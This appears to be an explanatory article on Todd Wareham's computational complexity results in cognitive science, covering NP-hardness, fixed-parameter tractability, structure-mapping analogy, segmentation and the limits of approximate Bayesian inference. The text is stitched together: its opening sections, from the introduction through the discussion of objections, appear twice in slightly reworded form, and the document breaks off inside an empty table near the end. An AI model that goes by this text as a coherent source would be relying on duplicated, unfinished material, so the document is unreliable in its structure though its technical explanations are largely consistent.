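# Todd Wareham's intractability results and the argument against AGI through learning

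## How does Todd Wareham show that a theory of the mind demands too much computation?

Todd Wareham is a computer scientist at Memorial University of Newfoundland who works on computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that classifies problems by how much time or memory it takes to solve them. He applies it mostly outside mathematics, to theories of how people think, to the design of robot teams and software, and lately to artificial neural networks. Many of his results concern a problem that someone has proposed a mind or an engineer solves. Wareham and his co-authors prove that no method can solve the problem in a feasible time for all inputs, unless a widely believed mathematical conjecture is false. Such results are now part of the debate over whether machine learning can produce human-level AI.

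Wareham's *CV* at Memorial University of Newfoundland lists first degrees in computer science (1985) and linguistics (1986), and a 1999 doctorate from the University of Victoria under Michael Fellows, who co-founded the theory of parameterized complexity explained below. His dissertation applied that theory to computational phonology, which is computer modelling of the sound patterns of languages. He has been a full professor since 2016. His main collaborator is Iris van Rooij, a psychologist and cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She also took her doctorate at Victoria, with Fellows as external examiner of her dissertation, *Tractable Cognition* (2003). According to Wareham's research proposal *Parameterized Complexity Analysis in Cognitive Science*, he and van Rooij developed the method independently in their dissertations and began to collaborate in 2006.

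Wareham did not co-write "Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" (2024), which argues that reaching human-level AI by machine learning is intractable, though readers often link him to it. Its authors are van Rooij, Olivia Guest, Federico Adolfi, Ronald de Haan, Antonina Kolokolova and Patricia Rich, and it is not in the *Publications (by area)* list that Wareham keeps at Memorial University of Newfoundland. The confusion is understandable because Kolokolova is his colleague at Memorial, he has written papers with at least four of the six, and the paper cites seven works he co-authored.

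### What makes a problem intractable

A computational problem specifies precisely which inputs are given and which output is wanted for each. For example, suppose a host has a guest list and a list of the pairs who quarrel, and wants to remove as few people as possible so that no quarrelling pair remains. Computer scientists call this problem Vertex Cover. The problem doesn't include the steps for finding whom to remove. Similarly, a computational-level theory of a mental ability, such as recognising faces or drawing analogies, specifies what problem the mind solves but not how the mind solves it.

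Complexity theorists measure how the number of steps a method takes grows with the size of its input, n. If the number grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, the method runs in polynomial time. If it grows like 2ⁿ, the method runs in exponential time, and each added item doubles the work. In a table from *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity* (van Rooij, 2018), an n² method takes 1.67 minutes to process 1,000 items, while a 2ⁿ method takes 1.75 minutes to process 20.

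In *How hard is cognitive science?*, which Wareham co-wrote, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) consider an input of 100 observations. An exponential method needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰, while fewer than 10¹⁸ seconds have passed since the universe began. Even at a billion billion steps a second, a computer would need some 40,000 years, and every ten further observations would multiply that time by about a thousand. Because exponential time grows this quickly, a problem is usually called intractable if no method solves it in polynomial time for all inputs.

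Failing to find such a method does not prove that none exists. Arguments that none exists rely on two classes of problems, P and NP. P contains the problems that some method can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions some method can check in polynomial time. If the host needs a fixed number of guests, say ten, the guest-list problem belongs to NP, because anyone given ten names can quickly check them against the list of quarrels, though finding those names may take much longer.

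A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. Researchers show this with a reduction, which is a fast way of using a solver for one problem to solve another. For example, if the host wants the largest possible party without quarrels, the host can find the shortest strike list and invite everyone who isn't on it. A fast method for striking guests therefore also gives a fast method for choosing the party, so striking is at least as hard as choosing. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, one reduces a problem already known to be NP-hard to the new one in the same way.

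Such a proof is a worst-case result. It implies that every method is slow on some inputs, but it doesn't show whether those inputs occur in practice.

It also depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP. If the two classes were equal, every problem in NP would have a fast method. Most researchers believe they differ, but nobody has proved it since 1971, as Maier (2026) wrote in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* on 25 November 2026. Long-open problems have recently been solved in quick succession. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart that specialists had regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. P ≠ NP itself is still unproved, and the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade thinks a proof will need new mathematical methods, as 张 (2026) reported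 in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. So in early December 2026 Wareham's hardness results remain conditional, like all others that rely on NP-hardness.

### Inputs that are large but easy

Often a problem is hard only because one feature of the input can be large. Suppose the host has 1,000 guests and is willing to strike at most ten. The host can pick any pair who quarrel and, since one of the two has to go, try removing each in turn. In each case, the host finds a pair who still quarrel and again tries both options. Every choice uses up one of the ten removals, so there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of choices to explore. At about 1,000 steps each, the search takes about a million steps. Trying every subset of the guests would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, a number with 302 digits, and even trying only the groups of ten would take about 2.6 × 10²³.

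This algorithm's running time is on the order of 2ᵏ·n, where k is the number of removals. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·nᶜ, where c is a constant and f is any computable function, no matter how fast it grows. Because f depends only on k, n may be large as long as k is small. The parameter can also combine several features.

Not every problem allows this. If the host must find ten guests among whom nobody quarrels, the known methods have an exponent on n that grows with the number of guests wanted. This problem is W[1]-hard, which is the parameterized counterpart of NP-hard. (The earlier reduction does not contradict this, because striking ten guests out of 1,000 corresponds to inviting 990, which turns the small number into a large one.) W[1]-hardness is evidence that no f(k)·nᶜ algorithm exists, but not proof, because it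 rests on a further unproved conjecture. That conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP, so proving P ≠ NP would not settle it.

### From a hardness proof to a better theory

Wareham applies this mathematics to psychology because people think fast, so a theory that says they solve a problem nothing could solve fast must be wrong somewhere. In his proposal, he calls polynomial-time solvability a necessary but not sufficient condition for a plausible theory of a mental ability. On his *Research Interests* page at Memorial University of Newfoundland, he describes the purpose as diagnosis, which means finding where the intractability comes from and using that to revise the theory.

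1. State the theory as a computational problem. Psychologists often put their theories in words, so this step can force choices that the theory's inventor never made.
2. Prove that the problem is NP-hard, or find a fast algorithm, in which case there is nothing to repair.
3. List features of the input that might be small in real life, from the psychological literature or from earlier guesses about what makes the task difficult.
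4. Determine which of these features, alone or together, make the problem fixed-parameter tractable. Wareham calls the resulting overview an "intractability map".
5. Revise the theory so that it applies only where the right features are small.
6. Check the restriction against people. Van Rooij asks for two things here: evidence that the feature really is small in everyday situations, and a laboratory test of whether performance breaks down when it is large.

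The fourth step involves many combinations of features, since ten features have 1,023, but two rules shorten it. If a problem is tractable when certain features are small, it is also tractable when more features are small. If it is intractable when every feature in a group is small, it is also intractable when only some of them are.

### A worked case: analogy

*Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models* (2008), by van Rooij, Evans, Wareham and two colleagues, applied the method to Dedre Gentner's 1983 structure-mapping theory of analogy. In Gentner's theory, a person represents a concept as a network. The network has objects at the bottom, such as the sun and a planet, then predicates that relate objects ("attracts", "revolves around"), and above those, predicates that relate other predicates ("causes"). A person sees that an atom is like the solar system by mapping one network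 onto the other, nucleus to sun and electron to planet. Each node can have at most one partner, and when two predicates are matched, the things they relate must be matched too. The best mapping preserves relatively more of the higher-order predicates.

The number of possible mappings grows quickly with the size of the networks. Two networks of n nodes each have Σ C(n,k)²·k! possible mappings, summed over k from 0 to n, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k nodes out of n. With six nodes each, there are 13,327 mappings. With 18, there are more mappings than seconds since the universe began. Earlier work had shown the problem to be NP-hard, so the remaining question was which features of the networks made it hard.

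Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Gentner had turned the theory into a program in 1989 and found that it ran more slowly on an analogy between a composer and a general than on one between the solar system and the atom. They suspected that the causes were flatness, meaning few layers of predicates for the network's size, and repetition. Others had proposed that human working memory keeps analogies manageable by limiting how many things one predicate can relate. Running the program could never confirm any of these ideas. Unlike a hardness proof, which covers every algorithm, a slow run shows only that one algorithm is slow on an input, and a different algorithm might be fast on the same input.

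| Feature of the networks | Solar system and atom | Composer and general | Does keeping it small make the problem tractable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatness (nodes divided by layers) | 2.75 and 3 | 11 and 11 | No |
| Repetitions of one predicate label | 2 | 3 | No |
| Things related by one predicate | 2 | 2 | No |
| Predicates at the top of the network | 2 and 3 | 5 and 5 | No |
| Objects | 2 | 6 | Yes |

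Every published conjecture on the matter turned out to be wrong, as Wareham told first-year students in his lecture *How We Think*. The problem stays intractable even when the number of layers, the number of repetitions, the number of things one predicate relates and the number of predicates below the top are all small at once. By the second rule above, that single proof rules out fifteen combinations of restrictions. Another proof shows that the problem is still intractable when the number of predicates and the whole of the smaller network are small. Only the number of objects in the larger network can then grow, which fits the one useful positive result, that a fast algorithm exists when both networks have few objects.

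The negative half of this argument is solid. Anyone who wants to defend structure-mapping by appeal to working memory now has to name a different limit. The positive half is weaker. The 2008 paper offers the number of objects, six against two, as the natural explanation of why one example was slow and the other quick, but a theorem about how running time grows does not determine the running time on networks of eleven nodes, and there are only two examples. The paper also did not take the sixth step. Experiments would have to show whether the analogies people draw easily involve few objects.

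### A large search space is not the same as a hard problem

Analogy is hard to compute, but not because there are many possible mappings. Inferring difficulty from the number of possibilities is less safe for segmentation, the division of a stream into parts, as when a listener hears words in continuous speech. Adolfi, Wareham and van Rooij examine this ability in *A Computational Complexity Perspective on Segmentation as a Cognitive Subcomputation*, published in 2023 after a shorter conference version in 2022. They criticize researchers for letting unexamined assumptions about the size of the search space shape how they describe such an ability, and therefore which experiments seem worth running.

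An example shows why the assumption is risky. A sequence of 100 sounds has 99 places where a boundary might fall, so it has 2⁹⁹ possible segmentations, about 6 × 10²⁹. If the quality of a segmentation is the sum of the qualities of its segments, one can find the best way to divide the first sound, then the first two, then the first three and so on, storing each answer and reusing it in later steps. This requires scoring only 5,050 different segments. If distant segments affect one another's quality, this shortcut may no longer work, even though the number of possible segmentations is the same. Distant parts of an analogy do affect one another, because the choice of a partner for one object constrains every predicate that involves it.

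### Must the mind compute only tractable functions?

All of this presupposes what van Rooij named the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that people's mental abilities are limited to functions that can be computed with realistic resources. In her dissertation, van Rooij distinguished two versions. In the P-Cognition thesis, which she regarded as the dominant view, "tractable" means computable in polynomial time. Her own FPT-Cognition thesis requires only fixed-parameter tractability, for parameters that are small in practice. She later called the P-Cognition thesis "overly restrictive" in the abstract of a 2014 talk at the University of Groningen's *Grolog/AI event*. The guest list example shows why. Deciding which guests to strike is NP-hard, but it is easy when removing three is enough.

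The textbook for this approach is *Cognition and Intractability* (2019), by van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues, with Wareham as the fourth author. It teaches psychologists to carry out both classical and parameterized analyses and replies to the standard objections.

One objection is that real inputs are never the worst case, or never very large. Kube made it back in 1991 against a hardness result about vision, in a paper titled "Unbounded visual search is not both biologically plausible and NP-Complete". The reply is that if people face only easy inputs, the theory should specify which ones, because at present it covers all inputs. Once somebody proposes a restriction, parameterized analysis can test whether it makes the problem tractable, and the analogy case shows how easily a sensible-sounding restriction falls short. This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, though it puts the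 burden of proof on the psychologist.

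## How does Todd Wareham show that a theory of the mind demands too much computation?

Todd Wareham is a computer scientist at Memorial University of Newfoundland. His field is computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. He applies it mostly outside mathematics, to theories of how people think, the design of robot teams and software, and lately artificial neural networks. Many of his results start from someone's proposal that a mind or an engineer solves a certain problem. Wareham and his co-authors then prove that no method can solve that problem in a feasible time for all inputs, unless a widely held mathematical conjecture is false. Such results are now part of the argument over whether machine learning can produce human-level AI.

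Wareham's *CV* at Memorial University of Newfoundland lists first degrees in computer science (1985) and linguistics (1986), and a 1999 doctorate from the University of Victoria under Michael Fellows, who co-founded the theory of parameterized complexity (explained below). His dissertation applied that theory to computational phonology, the computer modelling of languages' sound patterns. He has been a full professor since 2016. His main collaborator is Iris van Rooij, a psychologist and cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She also earned her doctorate at Victoria, and Fellows was the external examiner of her dissertation, *Tractable Cognition* (2003). According to Wareham's research proposal *Parameterized Complexity Analysis in Cognitive Science*, he and van Rooij worked out the method independently in their dissertations and began to collaborate in 2006.

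"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" (2024) argues that reaching human-level AI by machine learning is intractable. Its authors are van Rooij, Olivia Guest, Federico Adolfi, Ronald de Haan, Antonina Kolokolova and Patricia Rich. Wareham is not one of them, and his own *Publications (by area)* list at Memorial University of Newfoundland does not include the paper. Readers often link him to it, which is understandable because Kolokolova is his colleague at Memorial, he has written papers with at least four of the six, and the paper cites seven works he co-authored.

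### What makes a problem intractable

A computational problem precisely specifies the possible inputs and the output wanted for each. For example, suppose a host has a guest list and a list of the pairs who quarrel, and wants to remove as few people as possible so that no quarrelling pair remains. Computer scientists call this problem Vertex Cover. It doesn't specify how to find the people to remove. Similarly, a computational-level theory of a mental ability, such as recognising a face or drawing an analogy, specifies what problem the mind solves but not the steps it takes to solve it.

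Complexity theorists count the steps a method takes against the size of its input, n. If the count grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, the method runs in polynomial time. If it grows like 2ⁿ, the method runs in exponential time, and each added item doubles the work. *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity* (van Rooij, 2018) tabulates running times in which an n² method takes 1.67 minutes to process 1,000 items and a 2ⁿ method takes 1.75 minutes to process 20.

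*How hard is cognitive science?* (Rich, de Haan and colleagues, 2021), which Wareham co-wrote, uses the example of an input of 100 observations. An exponential method needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps, about 10³⁰, while fewer than 10¹⁸ seconds have passed since the universe began. Even at a billion billion steps a second, the method would take some 40,000 years, and every ten further observations would multiply that time by about a thousand. A problem is therefore usually called intractable if no method solves it in polynomial time for all inputs.

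Proving that no such method exists is harder than failing to find one, and involves two classes of problems, P and NP. P contains the problems that some method can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those whose proposed solutions some method can check in polynomial time. If the host sets a limit of, say, ten people, the guest-list problem belongs to NP, because anyone given ten names can quickly check them against the list of quarrels, though finding those names can be much harder.

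A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Researchers show this with a reduction, a fast way of using a solver for one problem to solve another. Suppose the host wants the largest possible party without quarrels. The people who remain after the shortest strike list form that party, so a fast method for striking guests also gives a fast method for choosing the party. Striking guests is therefore at least as hard as choosing the party. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, researchers reduce a problem already known to be NP-hard to the new one.

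Such a proof is a worst-case result. It implies that every method is slow on some inputs, but it doesn't show whether those inputs occur in practice.

The argument also depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP. If the two classes were equal, every problem in NP would have a fast method. Most researchers believe they differ, but nobody has proved it since the question first came up in 1971, as Maier (2026) wrote in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* on 25 November 2026. Long-open problems have been getting solved quickly, however. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart that specialists had regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The Oxford researcher Varun Kanade thinks P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods, as 张 (2026) reported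 in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. So in early December 2026, Wareham's hardness results remain conditional, like all others that rely on NP-hardness.

### Inputs that are large but easy

Often a single feature of the input accounts for all the difficulty. Suppose the host has 1,000 guests and is willing to strike at most ten. The host can pick any pair who quarrel and, since one of the two has to go, try removing each in turn. In each case, the host finds a pair who still quarrel and again tries both options. Every choice uses up one of the ten removals, so there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of choices to explore. At about n = 1,000 steps each, the search takes about a million steps. Trying every subset of the guests would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, a number with 302 digits, and even trying only the groups of ten would take about 2.6 × 10²³.

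This algorithm takes on the order of 2ᵏ·n steps, where k is the number of removals. In general, a problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·nᶜ, where c is a constant and f is any computable function. Even if f grows very fast, it depends only on k, so n can be large as long as k is small. The parameter can also combine several features.

Not every problem allows this. If the host must find ten guests among whom nobody quarrels, the known methods have an exponent on n that grows with the number of guests wanted. This problem is W[1]-hard, which is the parameterized counterpart of NP-hard. The earlier reduction does not contradict this, because striking ten guests out of 1,000 corresponds to inviting 990, so the small number becomes a large one. W[1]-hardness is evidence that no f(k)·nᶜ algorithm exists, but not proof, because it rests on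 a further unproved conjecture. That conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP, so a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle it.

### From a hardness proof to a better theory

Wareham applies this mathematics to psychology because people think fast. A theory in which they solve a problem that nothing could solve fast must therefore be wrong somewhere. In his proposal, Wareham calls polynomial-time solvability a necessary but not sufficient condition for a plausible theory of a mental ability. On his *Research Interests* page at Memorial University of Newfoundland, he describes the purpose as diagnosis, which means finding where the intractability comes from and using that to revise the theory.

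1. State the theory as a computational problem. Psychologists often put their theories in words, so this step can force choices that the theory's inventor never made.
2. Prove that the problem is NP-hard, or find a fast algorithm, in which case there is nothing to repair.
3. List features of the input that might be small in real life, from the psychological literature or from earlier guesses about what makes the task difficult.
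4. Determine which of these features, alone or together, make the problem fixed-parameter tractable. Wareham calls the resulting overview an "intractability map".
5. Revise the theory so that it applies only where the right features are small.
6. Check the restriction against people. Van Rooij asks for two things here: evidence that the feature really is small in everyday situations, and a laboratory test of whether performance breaks down when it is large.

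Two rules shorten the fourth step, which matters because ten features already have 1,023 combinations. If a problem is tractable when certain features are small, it stays tractable when more features are small too. If it is intractable even when a group of features are all small, it is also intractable when only some of those features are small.

### A worked case: analogy

*Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models* (van Rooij, Evans and colleagues, 2008), which Wareham co-wrote, applied the method to Dedre Gentner's 1983 structure-mapping theory of analogy. In this theory, a person represents a concept as a network. Objects, such as the sun and a planet, are at the bottom. Predicates that relate objects ("attracts", "revolves around") are above them, and predicates that relate other predicates ("causes") are above those. A person sees that an atom is like the solar system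 by mapping one network onto the other, matching the nucleus to the sun and the electron to the planet. Each node can match at most one node in the other network, and if two predicates match, the things they relate must match too. The best mapping preserves relatively more of the higher-order predicates.

The number of possible mappings grows quickly with the size of the networks. For two networks of n nodes each, it is the sum of C(n,k)²·k! over k from 0 to n, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k nodes out of n. Networks of six nodes have 13,327 possible mappings, and networks of 18 have more than the number of seconds since the universe began. Earlier work had already shown the problem to be NP-hard, so the remaining question was which features of the networks made it hard.

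Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Gentner had turned the theory into a program by 1989 and found that it ran more slowly on an analogy between a composer and a general than on the one between the solar system and the atom. They suspected that the slowdown came from repetition and from flatness, meaning few layers of predicates for the network's size. Others had proposed that human working memory limits how many things one predicate can relate, which might keep analogies manageable. Running the program could never confirm any of this, because a different algorithm might be fast on an input where this one is slow, whereas a hardness proof covers every algorithm.

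| Feature of the networks | Solar system and atom | Composer and general | Does keeping it small make the problem tractable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatness (nodes divided by layers) | 2.75 and 3 | 11 and 11 | No |
| Repetitions of one predicate label | 2 | 3 | No |
| Things that one predicate relates | 2 | 2 | No |
| Predicates at the top of the network | 2 and 3 | 5 and 5 | No |
| Objects | 2 | 6 | Yes |

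Every published conjecture about this turned out to be wrong, as Wareham told students in *How We Think*, a lecture for an introductory science course. One proof shows that the problem stays intractable even when there are few layers, few repetitions, few predicates below the top, and few things related by any one predicate. By the second rule above, this proof covers fifteen combinations of these limits. Another proof shows that the problem is still intractable when the number of predicates and the whole of the smaller network are both small. Only the number of objects in the larger network can then grow, which fits the one useful positive result, that a fast algorithm exists when both networks have few objects.

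The negative half of this is solid, so anyone who defends structure-mapping by appeal to working memory now has to name a different limit. The positive half is weaker. The 2008 paper offers the number of objects, six against two, as the natural explanation of why one example was slow and the other quick. But a theorem about how running time grows does not determine the running time on networks of eleven nodes, and two examples are little evidence. The paper also did not take the sixth step. Experiments would have to settle whether the analogies people draw easily involve few objects.

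### A large search space is not the same as a hard problem

Analogy is hard to compute, but not because there are many possible mappings. In *A Computational Complexity Perspective on Segmentation as a Cognitive Subcomputation*, published in 2023 after a shorter conference version in 2022, Adolfi, Wareham and van Rooij check the intuition that a large search space makes a problem hard. They examine segmentation, the division of a stream into parts, as when a listener hears words in continuous speech. They criticize researchers for letting unexamined assumptions about the search space shape how they describe such an ability, and so which experiments seem worth running.

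An example shows why the assumption is risky. A sequence of 100 sounds has 99 places where a boundary might fall, so it has 2⁹⁹ possible segmentations, about 6 × 10²⁹. But if the quality of a segmentation is the sum of the qualities of its segments, one can work from left to right, using stored answers to find the best way of dividing the first sound, the first two, the first three and so on. Only 5,050 different segments ever need a score. If the measure of quality is changed so that distant segments affect one another, this shortcut may no longer work, even though the search space is the same size. In analogy, distant parts do affect one another, because the choice of a partner for one object constrains every predicate that involves it.

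### Must the mind compute only tractable functions?

All of this assumes the tractable cognition thesis, which says that people's mental abilities are limited to functions a brain could compute with realistic resources. In her dissertation, van Rooij distinguished two versions. In the P-Cognition thesis, which she regarded as the dominant view, "tractable" means computable in polynomial time. Her own FPT-Cognition thesis requires only fixed-parameter tractability, for parameters that are small in practice. She later called the P-Cognition thesis "overly restrictive" in the abstract of a talk at the University of Groningen's *Grolog/AI event* (2014). The guest list problem shows why, since it is NP-hard but a host who needs to strike only three people can solve it with little trouble.

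The textbook for this approach is *Cognition and Intractability* (2019), by van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues, with Wareham as the fourth author. It teaches cognitive scientists to do both classical and parameterized analyses, and it replies to the standard objections.

One objection is that real inputs are never the worst case, or never very large. Kube made a version of it in a 1991 commentary on complexity and vision, "Unbounded visual search is not both biologically plausible and NP-Complete". The reply is that even if people face only such inputs, the theory should specify which inputs those are, because it currently covers all of them. Once somebody proposes a restriction, parameterized analysis can test whether it makes the problem tractable, and the analogy case shows how easily a sensible-sounding restriction fails to do so. That is a fair answer, though it puts the burden of proof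 on the psychologist.

Another objection is that brains work in parallel, or might exploit quantum effects. Parallel hardware at best divides the time by the number of processors. Rich and colleagues estimate that an exponential-time algorithm would take about 10¹⁵⁰ steps for 500 observations. The universe has fewer than 10⁸² atoms, so even with a processor in every atom, each processor would have to perform about 10⁶⁸ steps. The motto of Aaronson's blog is that quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly by trying all solutions in parallel.

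Many psychologists prefer to answer that the mind uses heuristics or approximations, but that answer has its own difficulties. A subtler answer is to claim only that people behave *as if* they solved the problem. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018), again including Wareham, examined the five most sensible readings of "as if" and concluded that none of them avoids intractability.

The FPT version may be too permissive, because the function f can be so steep that an algorithm is useless even for small k. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) makes this point by treating "efficiently solvable" as a matter of judgement, but adds that most known algorithms of this kind behave reasonably. The evidence from people is also mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind*, a review, covers several cases where the P-Cognition thesis fails and the FPT version holds up, and one case in social reasoning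 where the tasks people find difficult do not match those that complexity theory ranks as hard.

Researchers also disagree about what to do with a hardness result. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, whom van Rooij quotes in her 2018 talk, hold that it eliminates the model, and they favour simple rules of thumb instead. Van Rooij objects that intractability turns up nearly everywhere. She lists fifteen purportedly intractable theories of vision, language, planning, decision-making and much else, and quotes Samuels's 2005 remark that modellers widely expect almost any interesting problem to be super-polynomial in the worst case. If so, a hardness proof alone cannot favour one theory over a rival, since the rival is probably hard too. Researchers then have to compare which restrictions each theory needs to be tractable, and whether people's situations meet them.

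## Can approximation rescue an intractable theory of the mind?

Bayesian models of thought are a good test of Wareham's argument, because many of the psychologists who build them accept the hardness results but deny that much follows from them. In a Bayesian model, a person assigns probabilities to possible states of the world and revises them by the rules of probability theory as evidence comes in. Such models fit human behaviour well in vision, language learning, movement and inferring other people's intentions. Doing the calculations exactly is NP-hard in general, and the usual defence is that the mind only approximates them.

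Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Alan Yuille made this defence in 2006. *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2010) quotes the passage at length. They conceded that full Bayesian computation is intractable for real-world problems, but saw machine learning, statistics and neighbouring fields as "rich sources of hypotheses concerning tractable, approximate algorithms that might underlie probabilistic cognition". In *Rational approximations to rational models*, Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010) applied the idea to category learning, using algorithms that draw random samples. These algorithms generate possible states of the world, the likelier ones more often, and count how often a hypothesis holds. With unlimited time, their output converges on the exact Bayesian answer.

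### The 2011 letter

Wareham, van Rooij and the computer scientist Johan Kwisthout replied in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), a letter to the journal *Cognitive Science*. Their example is most probable explanation, a calculation that many Bayesian models contain. The input is a set of observations, a set of hypotheses, each true or false, and a network of the probabilistic links between them. The output is the most probable combination of truth values for the hypotheses, given the observations.

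The letter's proofs come from earlier computer science. Shimony proved in 1994 that finding the most probable combination is NP-hard. Abdelbar and Hedetniemi proved in 1998 that finding one whose probability is close to the highest is also NP-hard. The letter also credits Shimony with proving that it is NP-hard to find an explanation that reaches some fixed probability, even one per cent, rather than the best one.

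Kwisthout and colleagues think brains probably run all kinds of quick and inexact algorithms, and they see great potential in Bayesian models. But they argue that calling a theory's computations approximate does not by itself make the theory tractable. If a modeller's sampling program runs fast and gives good answers, they say, it does so only on some inputs, which the modeller should identify. One restriction that suffices is low treewidth, which roughly means that the connections in the network are mostly local. If each variable also has few possible values, even the exact calculation is fast.

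### What "approximate" can mean

Suppose a colleague leaves a meeting early, and there are three hypotheses: she is angry, she opposes the plan, and she intends to resign. All three are true with probability 0.51 and all three are false with probability 0.49, so any mixed combination has probability zero. The all-false explanation is 96 per cent as probable as the best explanation, yet disagrees with it on all three hypotheses. The explanation that she is angry and opposes the plan but does not intend to resign agrees with the best one on two of the three, yet has probability zero.

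In *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij name each of these notions. A value-approximation is nearly as good as the best output by whatever measure the theory maximizes. A structure-approximation resembles the best output. An expectation-approximation is very likely to be the best output, but has a small chance of being entirely different. Achieving one does not guarantee another, so a psychologist who says that people approximate needs to specify which kind of approximation they mean.

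Sampling is one way to seek the third kind. In the example, a majority vote needs about 6,800 samples to identify the leading explanation with 95 per cent confidence. Halving the lead quadruples that number, so if the lead shrinks exponentially as the network grows, the number of samples grows exponentially.

How well a problem can be value-approximated also depends on whether one counts the people struck from the guest list or the people who remain. The host from the guest-list example can find a quarrelling pair, strike both people, and repeat until no quarrels remain. Any valid strike list must include at least one person from each of those pairs, so this method strikes at most twice as many people as necessary. But if the guests consist of 500 quarrelling pairs, it strikes all 1,000 people, while the best list would leave a party of 500. The shortest strike list always leaves the largest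 party, yet unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a party that is any fixed fraction of the maximum size.

Van Rooij and Wareham identified a general obstacle to approximation, self-paddability, in "Intractability and approximation of optimization theories of cognition" (*Journal of Mathematical Psychology*, 2012). A function is self-paddable if several inputs can be packed into one larger input whose solution contains the solutions to them all. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues report in "Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations" (online 2014, in print 2018) that many functions in theories of cognition appear to have this property.

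The guest list shows why packing matters. Suppose a fast method never strikes more than ten more people than necessary. The host could make eleven copies of the list, each with different names, and submit them as one party. At most ten strikes would be unnecessary, so at least one copy would have none, and the host could find it by choosing the copy with the fewest strikes. This would solve the original problem exactly and quickly, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

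A similar argument applies to algorithms whose answers merely resemble the best one. In the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of coherence, a person accepts or rejects each belief in a network so as to satisfy as many constraints between beliefs as possible. Suppose a fast heuristic were always wrong about at most two beliefs out of 100. Only 5,051 combinations differ from its output by two beliefs or fewer, so checking them all would find the best. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham use this reasoning to prove that no fast algorithm can keep its errors below a fixed number, however large the network. Their proof does not exclude an algorithm that gets 95 per cent of the beliefs right, because the number of combinations to check then grows exponentially with the size of the network. This gap matters because a psychologist would probably be content with 95 per cent.

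Expectation-approximation faces a broader obstacle. No fast randomized algorithm can be right with high probability on every input of an NP-hard problem, assuming that random numbers do not make such problems easy. This is again a worst-case result, so it does not rule out a fast algorithm that fails badly on a few strange inputs and succeeds on all the others.

### A heuristic computes something else

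A heuristic has no guaranteed bound on its errors, so the inapproximability proofs do not apply to it. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham object to heuristics for a different reason. Suppose a theorist claims that people compute an intractable function f, then adds that they use a fast heuristic H. On some inputs, H gives a different output from f. For those inputs, the theory and the heuristic predict different responses, so any result that confirms one counts against the other.

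Gentner's theory of analogy has this difficulty. She and Arthur Markman wrote in 2000 that a psychologically plausible process must simplify the search for the best match, at the risk of finding a worse one. If people do settle for worse matches, "people find the best match" is a false description of what they compute. The theorist should instead propose f_H, the function that H computes exactly.

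One could reply that H fails so rarely that the difference is negligible. The three authors answer with a result by Uwe Schöning. If H failed on only finitely many inputs, one could store their right answers in a table and have a fast exact algorithm, so H must fail on infinitely many. That is correct, but infinitely many failures can still be rare. There are infinitely many powers of two, but only 20 among the first million whole numbers. A psychologist might reasonably keep f as an idealization if people depart from it that seldom. The demand to revise f is strongest where the departures are common enough to show up in an experiment.

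Nor does lowering the standard necessarily help. Satisfiability, the first problem that anyone proved NP-hard, asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is a condition such as "a or not b". Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham consider a version that requires only a better-than-even chance of a correct answer, and count it as intractable. This holds only if the margin over chance is fixed, say at one percentage point. Beating a coin by a margin that shrinks exponentially is easy: try one random assignment, answer "yes" if it works, and otherwise toss a coin weighted very slightly towards "no". (The 2024 argument about machine learning also uses a better-than-chance standard.)

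Limiting every clause to two variables, on the other hand, makes the original problem exactly solvable in polynomial time. A problem's difficulty therefore does not always come from requiring a perfect answer.

### Birds and aerodynamics

Chater and Mike Oaksford offered a different defence. They wrote that an optimal function is part of the scientist's explanation, not part of the person's mental equipment. Birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics, so the difficulty of aerodynamic calculations doesn't stop them. People likewise behave *as if* they calculated the optimum.

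In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson proposed a method called rational analysis. The theorist specifies a person's goals and environment, makes minimal assumptions about computational limits, derives the best possible behaviour and compares it with data. Anderson called the step about limits "the true Achilles heel of the rationalist enterprise". Chater, Oaksford and colleagues suggested that theorists may sometimes need no assumptions about limits at all. Van Rooij and colleagues examined what it could then mean to say that people behave "as if" they were optimising.

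| Possible meaning of "as if" | Why the difficulty remains |
|---|---|
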